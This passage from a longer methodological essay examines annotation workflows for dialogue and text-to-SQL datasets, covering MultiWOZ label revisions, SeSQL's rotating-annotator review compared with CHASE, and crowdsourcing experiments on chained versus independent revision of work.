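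Early review doesn't catch shared errors, so later writers build on them just as they would have without a review.

### Passing a dialogue from worker to worker

Dialogue-system researchers had different people write successive turns years before SeSQL. These systems help users with tasks such as booking a table. They track what the user wants in a dialogue state, a set of slots and values such as `restaurant-area = centre`. Researchers often collect example dialogues with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another, the wizard, plays the computer.

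Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, divided this work among people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read all the earlier turns of a dialogue and added one. A worker playing the user might have to find a Chinese restaurant in the north of Cambridge. A worker playing the wizard entered the user's latest request in a form, looked at a table of matching restaurants and wrote a reply. The form also served as the label for that turn. Because nobody had to wait for a partner, the team collected about 680 dialogues, some unfinished, in roughly three days.

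Wen and colleagues wrote that this arrangement "seems to encourage workers to learn and correct each other", which is close to what iterative cross-review is meant to achieve. This was an impression, however, and they reported no count of corrections.

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) used the method on a larger scale in *MultiWOZ*, for which 1,249 workers produced 10,438 dialogues between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The paper says that several workers contributed to a dialogue, but later papers describe one pair of workers per dialogue, so it is unclear how often the wizard changed.

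The wizard's form kept its entries from one turn to the next, so a wrong entry could remain for the rest of the dialogue. Workers had to read the history before they continued, but Budzianowski and colleagues describe no separate step for checking earlier entries. A second group, who labelled the function of each utterance, could report errors, but they started only after all the dialogues were finished.

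An experiment with a model suggests how much an inherited state matters. Moradshahi, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Semantic Parsing for Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogues*, trained a model to update the state from the latest turn. On a corrected release of MultiWOZ, it got the whole state right in 81.2% of turns when given the correct previous state, and in 53.7% when it used its own prediction of that state.

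### What later teams corrected

*Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) still calls MultiWOZ the de facto standard for this task. Several teams have rechecked its labels.

Many of the errors were slips. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) found a wizard who had entered "Thursday" as a departure time and another who had typed "cent" for "centre". Other wizards recorded a request one or more turns late, or never. In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) then looked for values that had no basis in the dialogue so far. Wizards had apparently taken some of these from the search results. Such values appeared in 3,128 turns across 948 dialogues, an average of 3.3 turns per affected dialogue. This is what we would expect if wrong entries stayed in the form, although some dialogues may contain several separate errors.

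Not all of these errors need a reviewer. Zang and colleagues recommend a form that accepts only values from a fixed list or, for things like restaurant names, values that appear in the dialogue. This form would have rejected "cent" as an area. It would have accepted "Thursday" as a time, because the user had mentioned that day, but Zang and colleagues found such mistakes quickly by listing every value in each slot.

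Other labels were inconsistent because workers followed different rules. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, show two dialogues in which the clerk recommends All Saints Church and the tourist asks for more details. One wizard recorded the church's name in the state and the other did not. Either rule would work if everyone followed it, but a system that learns one rule loses marks on the dialogues labelled by the other. Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.3*, add that such differences can arise even when annotators try to apply the same rules.

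The fourth numbered revision, by Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, covers only the validation and test sets. The teams' methods differed, and so did the amount they changed:

| Revision | Method | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Eric and colleagues (2.1) | Crowdworkers checked every turn, then scripts standardised the values | States in about 40% of turns |
| Zang and colleagues (2.2) | Text matching and a new list of permitted values | States in 17.3% of user turns |
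| Han and colleagues (2.3) | A model's predictions and text-matching rules | For what utterances do: 24,405 added, 4,061 removed, about 16,800 modified |
| Qian and colleagues | Manual correction of the test set, then scripts for the rest | States in over 70% of dialogues |
| Ye and colleagues (2.4) | The researchers checked 2,000 dialogues twice | States in 41% of turns and 66% of dialogues |

These numbers are not error rates. For example, most of the changes in version 2.2 add other acceptable ways of writing a value, such as "6pm" as well as "18:00". The teams also looked for different problems, and versions 2.2 and 2.4 both started from 2.1, so the rows are not successive rounds of one review.

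Still, the comparison between 2.1 and 2.4 is discouraging. Crowdworkers had already checked every turn once, yet Ye and colleagues then changed the state in two turns out of five. Moradshahi and colleagues examined 200 random turns and judged 26% of them mislabelled. In two similar Chinese datasets, CrossWOZ and RiSAWOZ, the figures were 17.9% and 10%. Checking every item evidently doesn't guarantee correct labels if the checkers lack a clear rule or miss many errors.

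The 41% figure for changed turns makes errors seem more common than they were, because small error rates accumulate across the slots in a turn just as they do across the turns in a session. Each state has 30 slots, most of them empty, and Ye and colleagues changed only 2.1% of the individual values. If those changes had fallen at random, they would have affected 1 − 0.979³⁰, or 47%, of the turns. The true share is a little lower because several changes often fall in the same turn.

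Ye and colleagues checked only the values that were new at each turn, just over one on average, and then rebuilt the full states by accumulating these values from the start of the dialogue. One correction therefore repaired every later turn that had inherited the error.

Five computer science students compared the old and new labels in 50 dialogues. They preferred the new label in around 20% of cases and the old one in about 1%. This suggests that the researchers changed few correct labels to wrong ones, roughly in line with the 1% assumed for *f* above. But the researchers were working on their own project and went through everything twice, so a typical crowdworker may well spoil more correct labels.

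Many of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the gold answers. All eight models that Ye and colleagues tested scored higher on the corrected test set, by 5 to 17 points. The best one rose from 56.4% to 73.6%, although its training data had not changed.

### What rotation left behind

MultiWOZ workers could see the dialogue history, but a great many wrong entries survived, which shows that reading a colleague's work before continuing it is a weak form of review. The dataset can't be used to test the effect of rotating writers, because nobody collected a matching set of dialogues with a single writer each.

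With so many workers, no one person's habits could dominate the labels. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) found label errors specific to a single instance in 34% of conversations, and problems that came from the annotator in only 3%. But that count may understate the annotators' influence. If only half the wizards record the name of a recommended church, each omission looks like an isolated slip until someone compares dialogues, as Qian and colleagues did.

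Rotation also left in place a bias that had little to do with the workers. Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 possible destinations. The users followed goals that the organisers had set, so other writers would probably have produced much the same distribution. When Qian and colleagues tested the models on names absent from the training data, accuracy fell by 29%.

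Some disagreements remain after all the revisions. A user who asks for "a hotel with four stars" may want a hotel specifically or just somewhere to stay, and one of the slots distinguishes hotels from guest houses. Ye and colleagues used the whole dialogue to decide which the user meant, but their student raters tended to consider only what the user had said so far. As late as 2024, *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* reported a dialogue in version 2.4 where the user accepts a recommendation of All Saints Church and the state omits the name. Another reviewer could add the name, but the next might remove it unless everyone agrees on when a recommendation belongs in the state.

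## The SeSQL workflow, in which each annotator checks the last and adds one question

MultiWOZ workers read the earlier turns of a dialogue but had no separate step for checking them. Huang and colleagues required each SeSQL annotator to check and correct the previous person's work before adding anything.

The project employed 28 undergraduates as ordinary annotators and six master's students, three of them co-authors of the paper, as senior annotators. All studied computer science and knew SQL. In about half a year they produced 5,028 sessions with 27,012 questions, each with its SQL query.

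### How a session starts, grows and ends

Before anyone wrote a question, the senior annotators cleaned the 201 databases, which came from DuSQL, an older Chinese dataset. They filled in missing values and fixed duplicate keys and cells of the wrong type. Each annotator handled about 35 databases.

Every session starts with a query rather than a question. To keep the opening queries simple but varied, the team wrote 60 templates, queries with blanks for the tables, columns and values. The first query of the channel session would fit a template such as `SELECT [column] FROM [table] WHERE [column] >= [value]`. The seniors could use each template only once per database. They took 1,761 opening queries from DuSQL and wrote the other 3,267 themselves.

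The session then goes from one randomly chosen annotator to the next. Each has up to six subtasks:

1. Read all the earlier questions, to learn what the session is about and avoid repeating one.
2. Check and correct the previous annotator's submission, which usually consists of a question and a new query.
3. Write a question for that new query.
4. Compose the next query and leave its question to the next person.
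5. Return any corrections to the previous annotator, who can accept or dispute them. A senior decides disputes.
6. Ask to end the session, if nothing more comes to mind after the check.

To compose a query, the annotator first chooses one of seven kinds of transition from the previous query. The new query can show different columns, change the conditions, switch to another table, display the result differently, combine two queries, make several of these changes at once, or be unrelated to the previous query. The annotation tool then offers templates that fit the choice, and the annotator fills one in.

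Sessions have three to ten questions. If a senior approves a request to end a session, the senior rereads all of it, corrects any mistakes and writes the question for the last query.

After the sessions were complete, the seniors went through them again and rewrote each follow-up that depended on earlier questions so that it could stand alone. For example, "Which of those have live attention above 0.1%?" would become "Which channels with a market share of at least 10% have live attention above 0.1%?" They did this to make the data usable for single questions, but rewriting a follow-up also forces someone to work out exactly what it means.

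### One session and three annotators

Suppose a senior starts a session with a query for channels with at least a 10% market share, and three students, Mei, Bo and Lan, continue it.

Mei finds nothing wrong with the query and writes, "Which channels have a market share of more than 10%?" This is slightly wrong, because the query also returns Sport 24, whose share is exactly 10%. She then writes a second query that also requires live attention to be above 0.1%.

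Bo notices the mismatch and changes "more than" to "at least". The tool shows Mei the change, and she accepts it. Bo then writes the question "Which of those have live attention above 0.1%?" for her query. Next he wants to ask for the channel with the most live attention, so he writes a query that sorts the channels by live attention and keeps the first row. But SQL sorts from lowest to highest by default, so the query returns Sport 24 instead of City One.

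Lan can add the keyword `DESC`, which reverses the order, and send the correction to Bo, or she can leave the query unchanged and write, "Which of them has the least live attention?" Either way, the item is correct. If she overlooks the sort order and asks for the channel with the most live attention, the gold answer is wrong, and the next annotator has the first chance to catch it.

If that fourth annotator asks to end the session, the work divides as follows:

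| Person | Checks | Writes | Composes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | | | Query 1 |
| Mei | Query 1 | Question 1 | Query 2 |
| Bo | Question 1, query 2 | Question 2 | Query 3 |
| Lan | Question 2, query 3 | Question 3 | Query 4 |
| Fourth annotator | Question 3, query 4 | | |
| Senior | Everything | Question 4 | |

### Which errors the checks can catch

In many datasets, annotators write a query to answer an existing question, which they may misread. In SeSQL the query comes first, so even an odd query can become a good item if the question describes it accurately. Writing the question also works as a check, because a second annotator has to understand the query well enough to describe it.

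This doesn't help when both people misunderstand the database. If a table mixes schools with school districts, as in the BIRD example, one student may forget the filter and another may describe the query as counting schools. A question written from a query may also repeat the query's column names, which was the problem with Spider. Huang and colleagues asked for flexible, natural wording, but they don't report how often the questions repeat column names.

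In the equation for a single review, sending corrections back to the item's original writer should lower *f*, the share of correct items that a reviewer spoils, because a bad correction now needs the consent of that writer or a senior. It does not change the detection rate *d*, because errors the reviewer misses are never sent back. Those errors remain until the senior's final reading.

The senior annotators' own questions get less checking than anyone else's. Seniors write the last question of each session, after the ordinary annotators have finished with it. These last questions make up 5,028 of the 27,012 questions, or 19%, and the only later step where anyone reads them is the rewriting.

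An example session about films in Huang and colleagues' paper contains an ambiguous question that seems to have passed every check. The user asks which genre has the most films over 100 minutes long, and then, "What if we only count movies that cost more than ¥50?" The gold query drops the length condition, which is reasonable, but the user could equally well want films that meet both conditions. Probably everyone who checked the session read the question the same way, or looked at the query first and saw no reason to consider another reading.

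### CHASE, with one writer per session

In *CHASE*, Guo, Si and colleagues (2021) gave each session to a single writer and used other methods to get variety and correct answers. For one part of the dataset, CHASE-C, 12 students wrote 2,003 sessions from scratch, using 120 of the DuSQL databases. For the other, CHASE-T, 11 students, ten of whom had also worked on CHASE-C, translated 3,456 SParC sessions into Chinese.

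A CHASE-C student explored a database, received a minimum of three to five questions to ask, and began with whatever seemed interesting. After each query, the student saw its result, and the annotation tool suggested a random type for the next question. The suggestion could be to ask for another property of the same things, different things of the same kind, another kind of thing, a different display of the result, or some combination of these. Students could choose another type if the suggestion didn't fit or they had a better idea. Someone who always wanted to add a condition could therefore still do so, but had to reject most of the suggestions.

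SeSQL annotators choose the transition themselves, so variety depends on differences between them. Rotation adds little if most of them favour the same transitions. They most often change the conditions or the columns, and rarely switch tables or combine queries. In the film session, all three follow-ups change the conditions, and so do three of the four follow-ups in the original channel session. The printed sessions may not be typical, but they look a lot like the single-writer pattern that Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid. A project could easily combine the two methods by rotating the writers and drawing the question type at random.

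CHASE also had some early review. Nobody reviewed a session until it was complete, but Guo and colleagues checked every student's first 20 sessions and retrained students who had misunderstood something. The average student wrote 167 sessions, so one who misunderstood "between" could be corrected with almost nine-tenths of the work still to come. After the students finished writing, the researchers reviewed all the sessions and sent faulty ones back.

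The review of the first 20 sessions targets mistakes that one person would repeat in many sessions, while SeSQL's immediate check targets mistakes that would spread within one session. SeSQL dealt with repeated mistakes through training and meetings where annotators discussed common errors.

### What Huang and colleagues report about the workflow

The workflow may well have reduced bias and errors, as the people who watched the work for half a year say. But they had also designed it, and the only single-writer sessions they had from the same students for comparison were the early trials.

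Even without an experiment, the team could have reported how many submissions changed, how often the original writers agreed with the corrections and how the seniors decided the rest, since the tool sent every correction back to the writer. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work in spreadsheets, reports that about 40% of its tasks, which five experts created and reviewed, went through at least one revision. This shows that the reviewers did more than approve what they received. It isn't an error rate, since a revision may only improve the wording, and it doesn't measure the mistakes that remain.

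Instead, Huang and colleagues compare the finished dataset with CHASE:

| | CHASE-C | SeSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators | 12 | 28 |
| Sessions | 2,003 | 5,028 |
| Questions | 7,694 | 27,012 |
| Questions per session | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Easy queries | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Questions that depend on context | 71.2% | 65.5% |

Different stopping rules are enough to explain SeSQL's longer sessions. A CHASE-C session ended when the student reached the minimum of three to five questions, so the average was bound to be close to four. A SeSQL session continued until it had ten questions or an annotator ran out of ideas. Huang and colleagues attribute the longer sessions to the seven transition categories, which made it easier to think of the next query, rather than to the rotation of writers.

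SeSQL's lower share of easy queries may largely follow from its longer sessions. An easy query has at most one condition, and queries tend to gain conditions as a session goes on. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of opening queries and 3% of later ones are easy in both datasets. Easy queries would then make up 13.6% of SeSQL and 17.8% of CHASE-C, because opening queries are a larger part of shorter sessions. That would account for most of the five-point difference even if people wrote the same way for both datasets.

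CHASE-C had already made a much larger improvement with single writers. In SParC, 40.1% of the queries are easy. Its students broke a complex question into simpler steps, so few of their queries could be harder than the one they started with. Guo and colleagues dropped this method for CHASE-C, and the share of easy queries fell to 18.6%. The instructions evidently mattered a great deal, and they could be changed without rotating the writers.

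Huang and colleagues note that SeSQL has slightly more context-dependent questions than CHASE as a whole, but it has fewer than CHASE-C, which is the fairer comparison. Excluding the first question of each session, which can't depend on context, about 20% of SeSQL's questions stand alone, compared with 4% in CHASE-C's development set.

A new writer may be less likely to continue a colleague's line of thought than their own. The SeSQL team may also have labelled context differently, or annotators may have used the option to write an unrelated query. Some standalone questions are realistic, because people change the subject. Still, this is the only comparison in which rotation might have had a drawback, and it deserves a proper test.

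SeSQL also had more writers, which would have added the same variety across the dataset as a whole if the 28 people had each written whole sessions. Leaving out the seniors' questions, each SeSQL student wrote about 785 questions on average, more than the 641 per student in CHASE-C. But because SeSQL is larger, one student accounts for about 3% of it, compared with 8% of CHASE-C.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

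Huang and colleagues also trained a text-to-SQL model, IGSQL, on one dataset and tested it on another. If SeSQL covers a wider range of questions, a model that learns from it should do better on unfamiliar data. Before each run, the researchers removed any database from the training data that also appeared in one of the test sets. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the predicted query matched the gold query:

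| Training data | Tested on SeSQL | Tested on CHASE-C | Tested on CHASE-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeSQL | 61.7 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| CHASE-C | 4.0 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| CHASE-T | 12.1 | 19.4 | 42.3 |
| CHASE-C and CHASE-T | 12.9 | 33.4 | 43.9 |
| SeSQL and CHASE-C | 62.5 | 39.3 | 33.8 |
| SeSQL and CHASE-T | 63.8 | 24.6 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that SeSQL generalises better and is of higher quality. In the most striking comparison, a model trained on SeSQL scores 22.0% on CHASE-C, while one trained on CHASE-C scores only 4.0% on SeSQL. However, SeSQL's training set has 21,454 questions to CHASE-C's 5,141 and covers twice as many databases. A model usually generalises better when trained on four times as much data, regardless of who wrote the questions.

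The 4.0% is so low that it probably has another cause. The same model gets 22.5% on CHASE-T, although those sessions are translations from English about different databases. A model trained on CHASE-T also scores three times as high on SeSQL as one trained on CHASE-C. Each session in both parts of CHASE had a single writer, so rotation can't explain why the results are so much worse with CHASE-C than with CHASE-T.

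Differences in how people write SQL might lower a model's score on SeSQL. The evaluation compares the clauses of a predicted query with those of the gold query, so a query that returns the right rows can still count as wrong. SeSQL's annotators filled in templates that the tool suggested, which probably gave their queries a common style. A model that had learned another style would lose marks even when its query answered the question correctly.

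Training on SeSQL gives 22.0% on the CHASE-C test set, compared with 19.4% for training on CHASE-T. Huang and colleagues call the SeSQL result much higher, but SeSQL's training set is more than twice as large as CHASE-T's, its questions were originally written in Chinese, and its databases come from the same source as CHASE-C's. Given these advantages, a lead of 2.6 points is rather small.

The results for mixed training data are somewhat better evidence. Adding SeSQL to CHASE-C raises accuracy on CHASE-C from 35.7% to 39.3%, while adding CHASE-T lowers it to 33.4%. More data doesn't always help, but SeSQL is clearly useful for training. However, CHASE-T's translated questions could be a poor match for CHASE-C regardless of how many people wrote each session.

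None of these numbers measures whether the gold answers are correct. A model can learn well from data with a few per cent of errors, and if the training and test data share a mistake, reproducing it counts as correct. High accuracy within a dataset can also come from predictable queries. When trained and tested on the same dataset, IGSQL scores 61.7% on SeSQL and 35.7% on CHASE-C, even though SeSQL has fewer easy queries. SeSQL's larger training set probably explains much of the gap, but templates also make queries more predictable.

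Geva and colleagues tested models on writers whose work the models had not seen. This test is hard to apply to SeSQL because each session mixes several randomly chosen writers. Holding out every session that a few writers contributed to would remove a large part of the dataset, and the other writers would still have written much of the test set.

### Accuracy later in a session

If errors accumulated less in SeSQL, the gold answers late in a session should be more reliable, and a model's accuracy should fall less from one question to the next. Both papers give IGSQL's accuracy by position:

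| Position in session | CHASE-C | SeSQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 58.1% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 55.2% |
| 5 or later | 17.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy falls by about 15 points in SeSQL and by more than 31 in CHASE-C. This fits the claim about error accumulation, but errors in the gold answers could cause only a small part of the difference. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of an error after a wrong item, the error rate without review rose by only about four points, from 5% at the first item to 8.9% at the fifth.

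Most of the decline probably comes from the model. IGSQL uses its own previous query to generate the next one, so its mistakes accumulate even when every gold answer is right. SeSQL's longer sessions also gave IGSQL many more examples of late questions to learn from, and a fifth of SeSQL's follow-ups don't need the context.

### What a direct comparison would take

A rough calculation supports Huang and colleagues' view that a strict comparison of review timings would cost too much. In the same example, review at the end of a session left 142 of 5,000 items wrong, and review after each item left 120. Researchers would need about 20,000 items from each workflow to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and someone would then have to find the true errors in all 40,000. Because errors tend to cluster within sessions, the study would need even more items.

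Testing whether checking helps at all would take far fewer items. Without any review, 382 of the 5,000 items were wrong, and about 270 items from each workflow would be enough to distinguish that error rate from 120 in 5,000. This is roughly 50 sessions of SeSQL's average length for each workflow, or perhaps 100 to allow for related errors.

A test of variety could be small too. The same students could write some sessions alone and some in rotation, with the same templates and stopping rule, and the researchers could count how often two consecutive follow-ups used the same kind of transition. SeSQL already has a label for every transition. Guo and colleagues released such labels for only part of CHASE, and only in broad categories, so even comparing the finished datasets would give an incomplete picture.

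### Two variants from 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let annotators form their own opinion before they saw anyone else's. Their benchmark, *LSR-BEN*, tests whether AI models can find the first mistake in a written chain of reasoning about science or logic. They ask only for the first mistake because it is often unclear whether a later step that builds on it is also wrong. The same difficulty arises when counting errors in a session.

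Three people independently labelled each chain and explained any error they found. If they didn't all agree, each saw the others' conflicting labels and reasons and could change their label or write a rebuttal. If they still disagreed, they read the rebuttals and decided once more. The team kept labels that at least two of the three supported. It discarded about 15% of the chains, some because no majority emerged and others because the annotators found no mistake in the reasoning even though the answer was wrong.

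A SeSQL reviewer always begins with someone else's work and may anchor on it. Annotators who work independently and compare labels afterwards avoid this initial anchoring, but that method needs three people per item and doesn't suit freely written questions.

In the finished benchmark, all three annotators agree on 72% to 92% of the items, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, but the figures seem to describe the labels after discussion. Some annotators will have changed their labels because a colleague was right, and others because a colleague was persuasive or they were tired of arguing. The share of items on which they agreed before seeing each other's labels would be more informative.

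Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tried to reduce anchoring by dividing the work between organisations. The benchmark includes 120 expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each question has a rubric listing the separate claims a good answer should contain, about 45 on average. For questions on supply chains, manufacturing and accounting, experts from one organisation wrote the questions and reference answers, and experts from another wrote the rubrics. The researchers wanted the rubrics to reflect what an independent expert would expect, rather than how the question's author approached the problem.

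SeSQL also has different people write the two halves of an item, but they are students in the same department who attended the same training. Two organisations are less likely to share a misunderstanding, unless it comes from the source documents or from instructions that both received. A shared misunderstanding matters more in long rubrics, where later claims often build on earlier values. Shaik and colleagues note that one wrong figure can make a model fail several claims. Likewise, one wrong figure in a rubric could penalise a correct answer several times.

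For the other questions, the rubric writers either worked independently of the reference answer or broke it down into claims. Shaik and colleagues don't compare the error rates of the three methods, and the scores can't show which method produces fewer errors, because the method varies with the subject. Supply chains and accounting are among the hardest subjects for the models they tested, perhaps because the outside experts asked for things the question authors had not thought of, or perhaps because the documents are harder.

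## What happens when one person revises another's work

Several teams have studied how people revise each other's work on tasks such as describing photographs, reading old handwriting and marking errors in translations. None of the tasks involves SQL, but the results give an idea of how much revision improves the work and how often reviewers approve someone else's mistake.

### Working in a chain and working alone

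*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of organizing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk across three tasks. In the chain version of each task, workers saw what earlier workers had produced. In the parallel version, the same number of workers did the task without seeing each other's work.

| Task | Workers per version | Chain | Parallel | Significance |
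|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe 30 photographs | 6 per photograph | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.4 out of 10 | p = 0.04 |
| Name 6 invented companies | 6 per company, 5 names each | 6.4 out of 10 | 6.2 out of 10 | p = 0.02 for the last worker in each chain (6.7) |
| Decipher 12 blurred passages | 16 per passage | 65% of words | 62% of words | p = 0.73 |

For the photographs, five other people voted on whether each new description was better than the best one so far. In the chain version, the winner became the next worker's starting point. A separate group of raters scored the chains' final descriptions higher, but those descriptions were also longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241 without chains. Raters preferred long descriptions, and the extra length was enough to explain the whole difference in ratings.

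Later workers therefore helped mainly by adding details, such as a chimney nobody had mentioned. Adding details rarely improves a gold query, because a condition the question doesn't require makes the query wrong.

In 17% of cases, the next worker seemed to ignore the existing text and start again, and in another 13% the worker mostly cut text. Voting protected the chains from bad revisions, because a chain continued from the older version if the voters disliked the new one. SeSQL instead relies on the original writer to object to a bad correction, and the writer is less neutral than five strangers voting on it.

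In the naming task, each worker in a chain could see all the earlier names. The average rating rose along the chain, but the parallel workers came up with the best name for four of the six companies. Their names varied more in quality (a variance of 0.9 compared with 0.68), so they produced more very good names and more bad ones.

Seeing earlier names also made workers' suggestions more alike. In the chain for an online chat service, the first worker put "chat" in all five names, and the next two did the same. The first three parallel workers used the word in only three of their 15 names.

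For the third task, workers typed their guesses into a box under each blurred word. In the chain version, the boxes already held the latest guesses. A program then chose the most common guess for each word from all 16 workers. On average, chains did about as well as people working alone, but some chains went badly wrong. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", which a chain turned into "Please do ask about anything you need". After 16 workers, only 30% of its words were right, although several people working alone had deciphered nearly all of the passage.

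Little's thesis, *Programming with Human Computation* (2011), describes this chain as stuck in a local maximum. The wrong words fitted together into a plausible message, so changing any one of them made the text read worse. To reach the right answer, someone would have had to discard most of the text, which workers were reluctant to do. A worker on a different passage complained that it was hard to see anything except the words already there.

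The rule for choosing the final words may also have favoured the chains, because a guess that later workers left alone collected a vote from each of them. If a perfect judge had picked the right word whenever at least one person had guessed it, the parallel version would have scored 76% and the chain version 71%. This difference isn't significant either. The chains did not clearly save time. The 2010 paper reported that they did, but the time difference was no longer significant after Little corrected the analysis in the thesis for a few very long working times.

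### Adding to a session and checking it

A SeSQL annotator adds something new, as in the naming task, and also checks existing work, as in the deciphering task.

The naming results suggest that rotating writers adds less variety to new queries than one would expect from the number of writers, because each writer reads the earlier items first. Some similarity is desirable, since a follow-up has to fit the session. However, SeSQL's seven transition types and its rule against repeating questions may lead writers to make their queries more varied.

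However, Little and colleagues compared six people who saw each other's names with six who did not. They did not test one person writing all 30 names, who might well have been more repetitive than the chain. The experiment is therefore evidence that reading other people's work reduces variety, but not that a single writer would do better than a rotation.

The stuck chain is a worrying precedent for checking. A mistake can be harder to notice in a coherent session than in a single item. If the first query in a session uses the wrong one of two diagnosis columns and the next three follow it, the fifth annotator sees four consistent queries and has little reason to suspect the column.

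SeSQL annotators have an advantage over people reading blurred text because they can run a query and look at the rows. This helps them spot a query that returns the least popular channel instead of the most popular one, but it helps less when a query could use either of two columns and both contain believable diagnoses.

Little and colleagues suggest starting several separate chains and then continuing the best one. A text-to-SQL project could do this with the opening of a session, but it would have to discard the other openings or develop them into separate sessions.

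### Transcribing letters and speech

Revision did better in a larger test with volunteers. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues (2019), in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, compared two ways of transcribing letters from the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery collection. They divided about 3,100 registered users between the two methods on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. In the individual method, volunteers transcribed each line without seeing other people's text. In the collaborative method, they could open earlier transcriptions of a line and submit one of them, with or without changes. In both methods, a program combined the volunteers' submissions.

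An expert transcribed 19 pages from five randomly chosen letters for comparison. The researchers calculated the character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to match the expert's text, divided by the length of the text. The collaborative version was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the individual version on four, and they tied on one. Blickhan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.021, which is one-sided. The usual two-sided value is 0.042.

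They print exact error rates only for the five pages where the collaborative version did no better:

| Page | Individual | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| B | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| C | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| D | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| E | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Some of the collaborative version's advantage came from the difficulty of combining separate transcriptions. In one line, three volunteers wrote "cannot" and a fourth wrote "can not". The program aligned the words and produced "cannot not". Volunteers who can see an earlier transcription tend to adopt its spacing, which avoids this problem.

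The individual version did much worse on three pages. On two of them, the program had merged lines of small print, and many volunteers working alone had skipped the hardest handwriting. On the third, the system had not linked the individual transcription. The collaborative version still did better without these pages, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.007, so the result doesn't depend on them, although the typical difference may be small.

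The collaborative group was also much faster, finishing all its letters before the individual group had finished half of the same set. But a line counted as complete when about three volunteers agreed on it, and in the collaborative version they could agree by submitting someone else's text. When volunteers opened an earlier transcription, they submitted it unchanged about 80% of the time. Many were no doubt correct, but agreement among three people is weaker evidence of accuracy when they accept the same text than when they each read the line independently.

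Text-to-SQL projects would gain less from avoiding the merging problem, because a program can compare the results of two queries without combining their text.

In *An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription* (2011), Liem, Zhang and Chen combined revision with independent work. They had 147 students transcribe ten-second audio clips as a game. Each clip had two chains of transcripts. Players could edit recent transcripts from their own chain, but they earned points for matching the other chain, which they could not see, so a player who approved a bad transcript would usually score badly. A clip was finished when the last two transcripts in both chains matched.

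The resulting transcripts got 96.6% of the words right, compared with 93.6% when students transcribed clips from scratch. The two versions ran in different weeks and the clips may have differed in difficulty, which makes the comparison less reliable. The 93.6% also appears to be an average of single transcripts, in which case Liem and colleagues compared the work of several people with the work of one.

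In some chains, players corrected earlier mistakes. One player heard "red, red, red", a later one changed it to "Fred", and the next recognised the name "Rhett". But players changed a wrong transcript only 63% of the time, and only 63% of those changes brought it closer to the correct text. Out of 100 wrong transcripts, about 37 stayed the same, 40 improved and 23 got worse.

Players also wrote what they thought the speaker should have said, for example by fixing the grammar. Two people in separate chains can easily make the same correction. Hiding one chain from the other stops people from copying an error, but not from making it independently.

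### Translators revising error markings

Most of these workers were amateurs. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested revision with professional translators who regularly evaluate machine translation. The translators marked where each error occurred in the text, its type, and whether it was major or minor. They evaluated translations of news, covering 247 Chinese passages, each with 16 English versions, and 100 English passages, each with 13 German versions.

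Three translators first marked each document independently. One of them then revised their own markings, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised markings by an automatic system, either GPT-4 or a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody was told whose markings they were revising.

The table shows what they did, as percentages of the markings they started with. The first figure in each cell is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German.

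| | Own markings | A colleague's | A machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9 / 10.2 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
| Changed | 7.8 / 6.4 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 27.6 |
| Kept | 81.3 / 83.4 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 48.0 / 47.5 |
| Added | 30.1 / 41.0 | 59.2 / 54.6 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

Even when revising their own work, the translators deleted about a tenth of their error markings and added 30% to 41% more. Careful professionals evidently miss many errors the first time. Automatic systems had missed even more, since the translators had initially marked 2.7 times as many errors as those systems.

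The deletions are harder to interpret. Translators deleted a quarter of their colleagues' markings, but they also deleted a tenth of their own, so some of these deletions probably reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than disagreement.

### A second look or a second person

There is no perfect list of errors in a translation, so Riley and colleagues measured a list's quality by how well it agreed with another translator's. If revision helps, a revised list should agree better than the original with the list of a translator who worked on neither.

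They measured agreement in two ways. Overlap compares which characters two translators marked, with half credit when they disagree about severity. Ranking agreement is how often two translators' markings lead to the same verdict on which of two translations is better, or whether they tie. In the table, A and B are the two translators who revised each other's work, and the third translator revised their own. The last two columns show how agreement changes when only one list has been revised, either the third translator's or the one in the A or B position.

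| Measure and languages | Compared with | No revision | Third translator revises own list | A or B revises the other's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, Chinese–English | A | 0.306 | 0.321 | 0.344 |
| | B | 0.322 | 0.340 | 0.354 |
| Overlap, English–German | A | 0.324 | 0.346 | 0.362 |
| | B | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.352 |
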